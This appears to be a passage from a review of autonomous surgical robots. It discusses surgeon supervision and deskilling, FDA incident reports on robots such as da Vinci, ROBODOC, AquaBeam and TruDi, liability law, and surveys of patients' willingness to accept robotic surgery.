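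The precedent for one clinician supervising several machines comes from outside surgery. Agler says that self-adjusting ventilators could let staff look after more patients in a pandemic. A ventilator makes many small, mostly reversible adjustments, so a nurse who arrives a minute late can often still correct the problem.

A surgeon supervising a cutting robot must be able to take over quickly. Suppose a surgeon switches between two robots, watching each for 5 seconds at a time. A fault that begins just after the surgeon looks away goes unseen for 5 seconds, during which a drill advancing at 1 mm per second would travel 5 mm. Alarms would help with faults the robots can detect, but the surgeon is there mainly to catch the faults they miss.

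The need to finish some operations by hand also limits how many robots one surgeon can supervise. If one surgeon oversaw four robots and each had a 10% chance of needing a manual finish, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one did. The surgeon would then be busy with that patient while the other three robots worked unsupervised or stopped. Sharing a supervisor is reasonable only if each robot can stop safely, the tissue can tolerate a delay and another clinician is free to take over. A hair-harvesting robot might meet these conditions, but a robot cutting next to a major nerve or blood vessel would not.

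### Keeping the skill to take over

As robots improve, their supervisors get less practice at taking over. A surgeon who does 100 robotic knee replacements a year and has to finish 10% of them by hand gets ten chances to practise. If the rate falls to 1%, the surgeon gets one chance, probably on an unusually difficult case.

Surgeons seem fairly relaxed about losing the skills they would need to take over. *Automation in Surgery* surveyed 213 German surgeons about navigation systems, which display an instrument's position on a scan. The surgeons trusted the systems and thought only inexperienced colleagues might lose skill.

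The Berlin and Leipzig researchers had 21 medical students practise the skull operation five times, some with the automatic stop and some without, and then had all of them operate without it. Neither group injured any of the protected structures. This is encouraging, but injuries were already rare before the training, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference. It is also weak evidence about an experienced surgeon who has hardly milled a bone by hand for years.

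The evidence of decline in experienced doctors concerns judgement rather than hand skills. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, cite research in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths during colonoscopy when they went back to working without AI. They propose regular "AI-off" tests, in which trainees make a diagnosis and plan before seeing the software's version. They also note that the US aviation regulator expects pilots to keep up their manual flying. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes judging any such training by whether the surgeon still performs well once the guidance is gone.

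Surgeons supervising a robot that cuts would also need to practise operating by hand. Simulators could cover rare failures, and surgeons could do a set number of operations without the robot each year. At present, these manual operations would put patients at little disadvantage, since the hip and knee trials found similar results for robotic and manual surgery. They will be harder to justify if robots become clearly better, because some patients would then get a worse operation to keep their surgeon in practice. Hospitals might instead keep a few surgeons who mostly operate by hand and are on call for the other surgeons.

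### When supervision becomes nominal

The case for constant human supervision is that today's robots cannot detect much of what can go wrong, and someone has to finish the operations they cannot complete.

One objection to relying on supervision is that a clinician can be present, alert and legally responsible and still be unable to prevent harm. In Honl's study, surgeons supervised every robotic operation but did not prevent the torn tendons. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from a society of keyhole surgeons, warns that surgeons may passively accept a system's wrong recommendation. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) adds that teams may become unsure who is in charge when software makes a decision. EU law requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, but this helps little when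 the clinician sees no reason to intervene.

This objection is strong against relying on supervision to catch fast errors, because people are too slow to react within the time budget. It is a much weaker argument for removing the supervisor, since the robots still need someone to notice unexpected problems and finish the operation. The best level of supervision also depends on the task. In two surgical experiments, *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found that a robot did best with minimal supervision on a simple incision, while on harder tasks closer involvement improved the result but took longer. A surgeon's attention is probably best spent on approving the plan, checking the registration and watching during the few moments when the instrument is near something vital.

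Hospitals could also measure whether supervision works, which developers of robotic assistants tend not to do. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) mostly lists results on time, workload and comfort. For example, a self-moving camera cut the time for a task by about 25%. We can't infer from such results whether a surgeon would notice a fault.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, to show how often the software leads clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one. Hospitals could keep the same records for surgical plans. Staging faults in a simulator, without warning, would test supervision of the operation itself. It would show whether surgeons are paying attention and how far the instrument travels before they stop it, a distance manufacturers could compare with the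 margin their robot leaves. Counting how often surgeons stop the robot would not be enough, because a surgeon who never intervenes may have an excellent robot or may not be paying attention.

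## What has gone wrong, and who answers for it?

Most of the recorded harm from surgical robots involves teleoperated machines, which also do most of the operations. Much less has been recorded about robots that act by themselves. Patients have sued over robotic bone milling, and the FDA has received reports of serious injuries after waterjet surgery, but it is rarely clear whether the robot's own movements caused the harm. In court, an injured patient usually has to prove the cause before anyone has to pay.

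### What the FDA's database can show

The main public record is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of incident reports. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report to it, and that doctors and patients can choose to. A report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again.

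*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) calls this reporting voluntary, but it is voluntary only for doctors and patients. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports on keyhole robots examined in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016). The company whose product is in question therefore usually supplies the account of what happened.

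MAUDE does not record how many operations were performed, so researchers have to find that number elsewhere to calculate a rate. Many incidents also go unreported. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 0.46 reported malfunctions per 100 robotic procedures, while hospitals' own studies averaged 3 per 100. If the hospitals' figure is typical, about 85% of malfunctions never reached the database.

The reports seldom establish a cause. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, they often lack detail, several may describe the same incident, and the FDA warns against assigning blame based on them alone. *The role of manufacturer and user facility database in evaluating BPH*, a December 2025 review of prostate studies, concludes that MAUDE can reveal unknown problems but should not be used to calculate complication rates. The advice is sound, although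 one of the reviewers has ties to a device maker.

### Failures of surgeon-controlled robots

Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, nearly all about the da Vinci. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. US surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period. From 2007 the rate of reported deaths and injuries held steady at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. This is a minimum, because some incidents were not reported.

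| Problem | Reports | Filed as injuries | Filed as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved unintentionally or did not respond | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Some reports appear in more than one row. System errors injured few patients, but in 62% of the reports of system errors, the surgeons stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way.

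In one reported heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon carried on by working the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame poor training in handling such errors, so neither "machine failure" nor "human error" describes the case well.

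The people who reported a sample of 410 injuries attributed 62% of them to malfunctions and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team. But *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* covers 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021 and finds that most claims concerned human error. Both sources are probably skewed, because manufacturers have to report faults in their devices, while malpractice claims are about how clinicians behaved.

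We can learn little from these figures about robots that act by themselves. If a da Vinci arm moves without a command, it has obviously malfunctioned, but a milling robot is supposed to move on its own. Its most worrying failure is a normal-looking cut in the wrong place, which a surgeon might not recognise as a malfunction and so might not report.

### Injuries involving robots that act by themselves

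The waterjet robot AquaBeam has the most informative US record. *Aquablation, prostatic urethral lift and transurethral water vapor therapy* (Kaplan-Marans and colleagues, 2021) found 102 MAUDE reports on its procedure, Aquablation, from January 2015 to July 2020. It classed 79 of these (about 78%) as severe or life-threatening, compared with 52% of reports on a treatment that holds the prostate open with small implants and 15% of reports on one that uses steam. It also found four cases of a perforated rectum among the Aquablation reports.

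The percentages describe reports, not patients, so they don't mean that 78% of waterjet patients had a severe complication. Cutting tissue away is also a bigger operation than the other two, so one would expect its complications to be worse.

*Aquablation versus HoLEP in patients with benign prostatic hyperplasia* describes a patient whose rectum was perforated. Doctors treated the hole with suction from inside the bowel and diverted the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, then reversed the diversion four months later. During Aquablation, the surgeon watches the prostate through an ultrasound probe in the rectum, so a perforation could come from the probe, from a badly drawn boundary or from the jet, whose movement is the only autonomous part of the procedure.

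*Are adverse events during surgery for benign prostatic hyperplasia device related?* (Heidenberg et al., 2024) reviewed 873 reports on prostate operations and found that malfunctions did not account for most of the waterjet's serious complications. This is reassuring about the machine's reliability, but it doesn't rule out a problem with how surgeon and robot share the work, because a robot that accurately follows a badly drawn boundary has not malfunctioned.

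In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) counted 546 events reported for hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, of which 56% were hardware failures during surgery. But the FDA category they searched includes both arms that surgeons guide by hand and robots that mill bone themselves, so the total cannot show how often the second kind failed. None of these analyses covers robots that harvest hair or drill for dental implants.

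The record is so thin partly because few such robots exist. MAUDE also has no field for who or what was moving the instrument, so a researcher has to work it out from the written description, if it has enough detail. Surgeons also gained much of their early experience with robotic bone milling in Germany, years before the FDA cleared ROBODOC.

### A ROBODOC operation in 1995

About 10,000 patients in Germany had ROBODOC operations between 1994 and 2004, according to *Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007). Hospitals paid over a million marks for each robot. German law allowed the operations without the patient trials that the FDA wanted. The press was enthusiastic until patients began to describe serious injuries. Many patients sued, and some cases were still in court in 2007.

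*VI ZR 323/04* (2006), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, describes one of these cases. In September 1995, a surgeon used ROBODOC to give a woman an artificial hip. The operation took five and a half hours. The implant was in exactly the right place, but her sciatic nerve was damaged, and she has had trouble with her leg and foot ever since. She sued the clinic, its medical director and the surgeon.

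She argued that the operation's length pointed to a mistake. A medical expert disagreed. Setting up the robot and taking measurements took time, and the surgeon had also had to rebuild part of the hip socket, expose the nerve and cut through almost 15 cm of fat. The expert said that fitting a new socket in such a tight space can overstretch the nerve, and that a surgeon cannot always prevent this. ROBODOC milled only the thigh bone, so if the expert was right, the injury came from a part of the operation that the robot did not perform.

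The courts also accepted that choosing the robot was not a mistake in itself, because the doctors had reasonably weighed it against manual surgery. The Bundesgerichtshof found only one failing, that nobody had told the woman a new method might have unknown risks. She still lost because the doctors had warned her about nerve damage, the injury she suffered. One study found more nerve injuries with ROBODOC than with manual surgery, but it came later, in 2003.

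The robot had done its task accurately, and the woman could not prove that anyone had treated her carelessly. She received no compensation and had to pay the costs of her final appeal.

### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It is not a robot and moves nothing itself, but its problems are relevant because a cutting robot depends on the same kind of information about position.

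In 2021 Acclarent, which sold TruDi, announced that it had added machine learning that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points. In the three years or so before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was.

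Two of the patients had strokes after sinus operations by the same surgeon in Texas. In June 2022 the surgeon used TruDi to check the position of his instruments while widening Erin Ralph's sinus opening with a small balloon. Ralph claims in her lawsuit that the system misdirected him and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a blood clot. Her lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". More than a year later, Ralph still found it hard to walk without a brace.

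In May 2023 Donna Fernihough's carotid artery burst during the same kind of operation, according to her lawsuit, and she had a stroke that day. The suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that the surgeon, a paid consultant to the company, had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify either claim. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

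Recalls provide firmer evidence of errors in position. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a scraping instrument whose tip appeared in the wrong place on the screen. The FDA attributed the error to a software design change. The notice does not mention AI, and the recall does not explain the two strokes, because they followed balloon procedures. But it shows that a software change can make a navigation system display the wrong position for an instrument inside a patient's head. Integra began another recall in October 2025, covering 1,198 adapters that could make the system less accurate than specified when used with certain trackers, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

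The jump from 8 reports to at least 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show that AI made TruDi more dangerous, because nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after AI was added. Reporting habits can also change. Reports about the da Vinci rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013 while procedures rose 10-fold, partly because the manufacturer changed what it reported and the press took an interest.

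Broader evidence suggests that AI devices reach the market with problems that testing missed. Reuters reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of FDA authorisation, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules.

### Who would be liable for a bad cut?

Suppose a robot is milling a patient's shin bone for a knee replacement when one of the pins connecting the bone to the robot works loose. The bone shifts by 4 mm, but the robot keeps cutting and goes through a ligament. The surgeon presses the stop button too late, and the patient needs another operation.

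The patient could bring a claim for negligence or product liability. For negligence, the patient must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. For product liability, the patient must show that a defect in the robot caused the injury, but generally need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States, both depend mainly on state law, and product liability claims about a bad design or a missing warning can look a lot like negligence claims. In the EU, each country has its own negligence law, while a directive sets common rules on defective products.

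| What the investigation finds | Who is most likely to be liable | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon fixed the pin badly or skipped a registration check | Surgeon, and often the hospital as employer | Negligence |
| The hospital let an untrained surgeon use the robot or ignored a safety update | Hospital | Negligence |
| The robot's motion sensor was faulty or not sensitive enough | Manufacturer | Product liability |
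| The instructions did not warn that pins can loosen in weak bone | Manufacturer | Product liability |
| Nobody can establish why the robot kept cutting | Possibly nobody | Either claim may fail |

Several of these findings could be true at once, and a court can then divide the blame. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* describes a US case in which a woman died after surgeons missed a bowel leak following a robotic hysterectomy. The $1.2 million verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. In another case, a da Vinci arm allegedly moved by itself and tore a patient's liver. The claim, which alleged both a malfunction and improper use, settled for $700,000.

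Defendants won 78% of the robotic malpractice cases from 2014 to 2021. A patient injured by a robot that cuts on its own might find it even harder to win, because much of the evidence would be in software and records that the manufacturer controls.

**In the United States**, how a robot reached the market affects whom an injured patient can sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval (PMA) blocks most state-law claims over a device's design or warnings, because the FDA has already approved both in detail. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), 510(k) clearance generally doesn't give manufacturers this protection, so someone injured by a current bone-milling robot can usually sue its maker. If the FDA required PMA for more autonomous robots, patients would get better-tested machines but could lose most of their claims against the manufacturers.

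**In the European Union**, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the injury, as long as the patient shows that this is likely. This could help the claim in the last row of the table succeed. Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules, which require the patient to prove both the defect and the cause.

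A CE mark does not settle the doctor's liability either. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), a German legal article, explains that a court can still treat an operation as a new method even if the device has the mark. The doctors may then have stricter duties, as in the ROBODOC case.

### Should the surgeon remain responsible?

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that responsibility will increasingly extend to manufacturers and hospitals as robots do more of the operation. Today, a court can often attribute an injury to either a product failure or a surgeon's mistake. This is harder when the surgeon chose the task but the robot made the harmful movement, or when the surgeon made the movement while following a path the robot selected.

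Some writers compare hospitals with airlines, which buy complex machines, employ the people who operate them and earn money from the service. They argue that a hospital should be responsible for training, procedures and checks as well as for its surgeons' mistakes. The law has moved this way in at least one US state. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the da Vinci's manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, and that warning the surgeon was not enough.

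Responsibility is least clear when it depends on training. A surgeon accused of misusing a robot can reply that the manufacturer's course was inadequate, and without a standard curriculum or licence, a court has little to judge the course against. In other cases, a robot may stall without causing harm, but the patient may then be injured while a surgeon who is out of practice at operating by hand finishes the procedure. Both the stall and the surgeon's lack of practice then contribute to the injury.

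Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose two ways to settle such questions in advance. In a Robot Impact Assessment, those involved would list the robot's tasks, the legal requirements and the risks, and decide who must deal with each risk. "Robo-terms" would then assign responsibility for each stage of the robot's use. These are modelled on Incoterms, the standard trade terms that set when responsibility for goods passes from seller to buyer. For the knee robot, Robo-terms might state who must check the pins and how often.

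Such terms would help a hospital and a manufacturer divide the bill, and might prevent the accident by making sure somebody checks. They should not determine what the patient can claim, because the patient had no part in the agreement. A manufacturer with a popular robot could also use them to push most of the responsibility onto hospitals.

Others think the surgeon should stay responsible. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) reports the view that the surgeon in the room should make the final decisions, and quotes one surgeon who says that responsibility ultimately "falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon. There is a good case for this, because the patient knows whom to hold to account, and a surgeon who must answer for the result has a strong reason to reject a bad plan or stop using a robot that seems unreliable. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues agree that people still do essential work around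 even the most autonomous robots, such as choosing the strategy and positioning the patient.

But it would be unfair to hold surgeons liable for errors they had no time to stop, as when the drill reached the nerve although the dentist reacted promptly. It would also be bad for safety, because only the manufacturer can slow the drill or add a depth limit. Each party should answer for what it controls. The surgeon would answer for the choice of patient, approval of the plan, the registration check and any part finished by hand. The manufacturer would answer for what the robot does faster than a person can interrupt, and for errors in its software's plans that a careful surgeon could not spot. The hospital would answer for training and maintenance, and for having someone available who can complete the operation.

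Existing law could support most of this division, but only if someone can reconstruct the accident. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues want a standard reporting system that includes near misses, but acknowledge that hospitals may withhold reports for fear of being sued. Robots could make reporting easier by automatically recording their position, any warnings and each change of control. If every report also stated whether a person or the robot was moving the instrument, researchers could count the failures of autonomous functions separately.

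## What do patients say they would accept?

In two studies of surgical patients, 56% and 73% said they would let a robot carry out part of their operation while a surgeon watched. Far fewer patients said they would let a robot make decisions that could leave them disabled. But the operations were hypothetical, and patients' answers depended on how the researchers described the robot.

### The Vanderbilt interviews

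The most detailed study is *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, from July 2026. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery, 23 of them with a surgeon-controlled robot. The interviewers described a semi-autonomous robot, which performs some actions without the surgeon's control. Participants rated their willingness on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the top two answers as highly willing.

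| What the patient would be agreeing to | Highly willing |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous surgery in general | 56% |
| A robot that controls the instruments | 43% (46% in the study's abstract) |
| A robot that makes decisions that could cause a disability | 14% |

More people accepted semi-autonomous surgery in general than accepted a robot controlling the instruments, which is odd because a robot cannot cut by itself without controlling them. The general idea may have sounded more attractive than the details. For a robot that mills bone to an approved plan, the 43% who accepted robot control of the instruments is probably the better guide.

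Participants also rated how much control the surgeon and the robot should each have. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation, but 38% wanted the robot to have high control over the instruments. "High" meant more than an equal share, which the surgeon and the robot cannot both have, so some participants evidently did not read the scale as the researchers intended.

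Several patients liked the idea of a machine that does not tire, including a man who had once been fifth or sixth on his surgeon's list for the day. Others feared a glitch that the surgeon would notice too late. Some also asked whether a surgeon who had come to rely on the robot could still finish the operation without it.

The percentages are rough. With 50 participants, sampling error alone means the true figure for general willingness could be between about 42% and 69%. The participation rate was only 9.7%, and the people who agreed to spend up to an hour discussing robots may have been unusually interested in them. The interviewers also began by presenting several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery.

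They avoided the term "AI" so that people would think about the machine operating on them rather than diagnostic software. This was sensible, but a patient whose surgeon says AI will guide the cuts might react differently. At least one participant brought up AI anyway and said patients should know about it.

### Surveys that compare levels of autonomy

Shen (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, compared the attitudes of 1,221 US adults to surgeon-controlled, "semiautonomous" and "autonomous" robots. Participants viewed the "autonomous" robot least favourably.

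The labels are misleading, however. Shen's semiautonomous robot guides the surgeon but never acts independently, so it is more like a navigation system than a milling robot. The autonomous robot performs tasks "without direct interaction with the surgeon". Neither is a robot that cuts by itself under a surgeon's supervision. Shen did not ask about one, so the survey cannot show that the public accepts it.

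The respondents were also an unusual group. Shen recruited them in October 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each. Three quarters had a college degree. Because the more educated respondents viewed the autonomous robot more favourably, the survey probably overstates how favourably the public views it.

A Dutch survey comes closer to real practice. *Exploring Factors Influencing Patients Willingness to Consent to (Robotic-Assisted) Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Lemmens, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, asked 305 people to imagine they had broken a hip in a cycling accident. They rated five ways of replacing the hip from 1 to 5, then chose the one they would want.

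| Who operates | Trust | Willingness | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon by hand | 3.94 | 3.94 | 5.6% |
| Surgeon with a robot | 4.12 | 4.00 | 19.0% |
| Surgeon with a robot and a technician | 4.10 | 3.97 | 62.0% |
| Robot by itself, with a surgeon supervising closely | 3.73 | 3.37 | 12.8% |
| Surgeon controlling a robot from another location | 3.50 | 3.02 | 0.7% |

More than twice as many people chose the autonomous robot as chose manual surgery, though on average participants trusted the robot less and were less willing to have it. The survey does not support Lemmens's conclusion that participants preferred autonomous to manual surgery, because it recorded only first choices. The 81% who chose a surgeon using a robot were not asked which of the other methods they would choose if that one were unavailable, so the share of all participants who prefer the autonomous robot to manual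 surgery could be anywhere from 13% to 94%.

The ratings suggest that most respondents would choose a surgeon operating by hand. Opinions on the autonomous robot were also more divided, so a few enthusiasts could have made it their first choice while many others disliked it.

People rated remote surgery, in which a surgeon controls every movement, below a robot that acts by itself with a surgeon in the room. They seem to care more about having a surgeon present than about having one control the robot. The scales of autonomy do not include the surgeon's location, so a patient could reasonably object to a remote Level 1 operation and accept a Level 2 one with a surgeon in the room.

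The Delft sample has its own biases, since Lemmens recruited people through LinkedIn, the university and word of mouth, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. The descriptions may also have favoured the robots. They mentioned the robots' precision, whereas the surgeon working by hand would operate "without any robotic assistance or advanced technology". The imagined autonomous robot prepared the whole joint and positioned the implant, which is more than any current robot does.

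### Patients about to have ear surgery

Jank, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Acceptance of patients towards task‐autonomous robotic cochlear implantation*, asked about a specific robot and task. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve in people with severe hearing loss. To reach the inner ear, a surgeon normally removes part of the bone behind the ear. The robot would instead drill a tunnel through a gap about 2.5 mm wide, next to the nerve that moves the face.

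The team surveyed 51 adult patients in Vienna, and the parents of 12 children, the day before a conventional implant operation. An information sheet described how the robot would drill by itself while the surgeon monitored it. Of the adults, 37 (73%) said they would be likely or fairly likely to have the robot drill, as did the parents of 10 of the 12 children. Every participant considered it important that the supervising surgeon could do the operation without the robot.

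These patients had thought about the operation and knew what the robot would do, so their answers are more convincing than those of paid online volunteers. But they were all about to have the conventional operation, so they were not choosing between the two methods.

The robot navigates using small screws that a surgeon must put into the skull beforehand, under local anaesthetic. When told about this, around a third of the patients who had accepted the robot did not want the extra procedure, which leaves roughly half of all the adults willing to accept everything the robot would require.

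Some of the support was also based on benefits that nobody had demonstrated. About three quarters of the participants expected fewer complications with the robot, although there were no data comparing complication rates. Two thirds of the adults expected a shorter operation, but in the first trial on patients, robotic operations took about four hours and conventional ones took an hour and a half.

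With such different robots in the questions, it would be a mistake to average the percentages from these studies.

| Study and its term | What the robot would do | Nearest level on Yang's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt interviews: "semi-autonomous" | Perform some actions without the surgeon's control | 2 or above |
| Shen: "semiautonomous" | Guide the surgeon | 0 or 1 |
| Shen: "autonomous" | Perform tasks without direct interaction with the surgeon | 2 or above |
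| Lemmens: "autonomous" | Replace the whole hip under close supervision | 2 or above |
| Jank and colleagues: "task-autonomous" | Drill a tunnel to the inner ear while the surgeon monitors | 2 |

Future surveys could avoid the problem by describing who does what, as the survey about blame in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* does. That survey's five scenarios specify who decides that the patient needs surgery, who plans the operation and who decides where to cut.

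### Dental patients and people treated by robots

Researchers have asked dental patients more about software than about robots. Kostov and Yordanova (2025) surveyed dentists, students and patients for *Attitudes of dentists and patients towards the introduction of artificial intelligence*. About 45% of participants supported using AI to collect and analyse data, but only 10.8% of patients and 3.8% of dentists trusted a diagnosis made entirely by AI. The results fit the Vanderbilt pattern, in which people accept a machine's help more readily than its decisions.

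Dental professionals in the Indian city of Lucknow were also cautious about being patients themselves. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceptions of Dental Professionals Regarding Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, over 60% believed that robots could reduce errors in root canal treatment, but 48% were reluctant to be treated with robotics or AI. So people can believe that robots could reduce errors and still not want to be treated by one. However, the question combined robots with AI, so some of the 48% may not have been thinking of a robot operating on them.

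Very little evidence comes from people treated by a robot acting on its own. Xing Gao and colleagues report that the six Yakebot patients were satisfied, but these patients had reported almost no anxiety beforehand (0.5 out of 10 on average). The study of Perceptive's crown robot excluded very anxious patients. These results suggest that willing patients tolerate the treatment well, but we can't infer from them how many other patients would agree to it, or how people feel after a robotic operation that has gone badly.

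### The technology acceptance model

Many of these studies try to explain people's answers with some version of the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1985 to predict whether people would use new computer systems. In the original model, people's attitude to a technology depends on its perceived usefulness (whether they think it will help them) and perceived ease of use. Their attitude shapes their intention to use it, which affects whether they do.

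Researchers measure each factor with several questions, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then calculate how well the scores predict a person's willingness.

The model does not fit surgery well, because the surgeon, not the patient, uses the robot. Lemmens therefore replaced ease of use with perceived complexity, meaning how hard the procedure seems to perform and understand, and added trust and familiarity. Shen added several kinds of risk. The Vanderbilt team used a version designed for health information technology. Its participants gave favourable answers, averaging 12.4 out of 15 for attitude, but the questions were about managing one's health and looking up information, so people who answered favourably may still not want a robot to operate on them.

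In the Delft survey, the model accounted for 71% of the variation in willingness to have the autonomous operation. Trust was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.71 against 0.12 for usefulness. The coefficient measures how strongly one factor is associated with willingness when the others are held constant. But the questions about trust and willingness overlap. One trust statement was "This surgical procedure is safe", and one willingness statement was "I would feel safe undergoing surgery in this situation". People who agree with one will almost certainly agree with the other, so the result is weaker evidence about the causes of willingness than the figure suggests.

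A more basic problem with Shen's model is that the questions on safety and reliability got inconsistent answers. Shen concludes that views on these two factors and on efficiency drive attitudes. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer questions on the same factor, where 1 is perfect consistency and Shen treats anything below 0.5 as low. The safety questions scored 0.22 and the reliability questions 0.26, so it is unclear what they measured.

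The questions about lost time and inconvenience scored much better, at 0.75, and this factor also had the largest effect in the model. But according to the survey's abstract, people were less concerned about time. The model is therefore poor evidence that patients care most about safety, though they may well do so.

### What changes people's answers

Patients' willingness to accept a robot depends partly on **the operation**. Vanderbilt participants were more willing to have a robot remove an appendix than operate on a brain. *Dental Robotics*, a 2021 review, cites a finding that willingness falls as the treatment becomes more invasive. Patients seem to be judging the danger of the whole operation, which may differ from the danger of the robot's part in it.

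In Vienna, adult patients became less willing to have the robot if a nerve ran along an abnormal path, while parents became more willing to choose it for their child. Jank and colleagues think the patients misunderstood, because planning the drill's path on a scan should make the operation safer. That argument is reasonable for a robot that follows a plan, but the patients' caution would be justified for a robot that learns from examples, which may not include unusual anatomy. The Johns Hopkins gallbladder team, for instance, left unusual organs out of its training data.

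**A surgeon's recommendation** can change a patient's mind. Fourteen of the 51 adults in Vienna were reluctant to have the robot, but six of them would reconsider if their surgeon advised it, which would leave eight (16%) opposed. Both reluctant parents would also reconsider. Vanderbilt participants said they would be more inclined to agree if their surgeon recommended the robot or explained it thoroughly. Patients' consent may therefore depend heavily on the judgment of surgeons, who can also overrate a machine.

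**Information** usually makes people more positive about robotic surgery, at least when it comes from people who favour it. Brar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic surgery*, asked 216 UK adults how comfortable they were with robotic surgery before and after reading a short passage. The passage explained that a surgeon operates the machine and listed less pain, faster recovery and greater precision as potential benefits, but it mentioned no risks. Comfort rose by a statistically significant amount, but the median stayed at 7 on a 10-point scale, so the change was small.

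A live demonstration had a larger effect. At a Swiss hospital's open day, described in *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery* (2025), visitors watched a spine robot work on a mannequin, tried it themselves and talked to surgeons and company representatives. The share who felt reassured by the idea of a robot in the operating theatre rose from 61% before the demonstration to 82% after it. The event would have promoted the robot whether or not it improved anyone's surgery. The researchers warn that promoting robots may lead people to overlook navigation systems, which are reported to be about as accurate.

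Neither study tested how people respond when they also hear about the drawbacks. A fairer experiment would tell one group only about a hip robot's accuracy and another about both its accuracy and the dislocations in Honl's trial. Knowing more might not make people more accepting. In the Delft survey, people who were more familiar with hip replacement and robotic surgery were slightly less willing to have the autonomous operation, after Lemmens controlled for trust and the other factors.

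Age has no consistent effect on willingness. In Vienna, the reluctant patients were 35 on average and the most willing were 61, but Shen found no link with age. Clinics should not assume that older patients are more likely to refuse.

### Do people think robots already operate alone?

*Patient Perceptions of Minimally Invasive Robotic Surgery*, a 2026 review of 12 questionnaire studies with 35,769 participants, reports that many people believed today's surgeon-controlled robots act by themselves. In a mainly American survey that Boys and colleagues published in 2016, 21% thought the robot had some autonomy. At the Swiss open day, 80% said a robot could not make its own decisions, though almost a quarter of the visitors worked in health care.

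The highest figure comes from *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, a November 2026 survey of 116 patients, most of whom were at a first consultation. In that survey, 69% believed that a robot could perform most or all of the operation. Some may have meant that robots will be able to one day, or that a surgeon would be steering the robot. Even after surgery, 8 of the 50 people in the Vanderbilt study did not know whether a robot had been involved in their operation.

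Brar and colleagues consider such misconceptions a major barrier to acceptance, because several of their respondents disliked the idea of surgery outside human control. The spine survey suggests that believing a robot can do most or all of an operation does not always make people uncomfortable. Only 14 of its 116 respondents were uncomfortable with surgical robots, so at least 66 (57%) must have held that belief without being uncomfortable.

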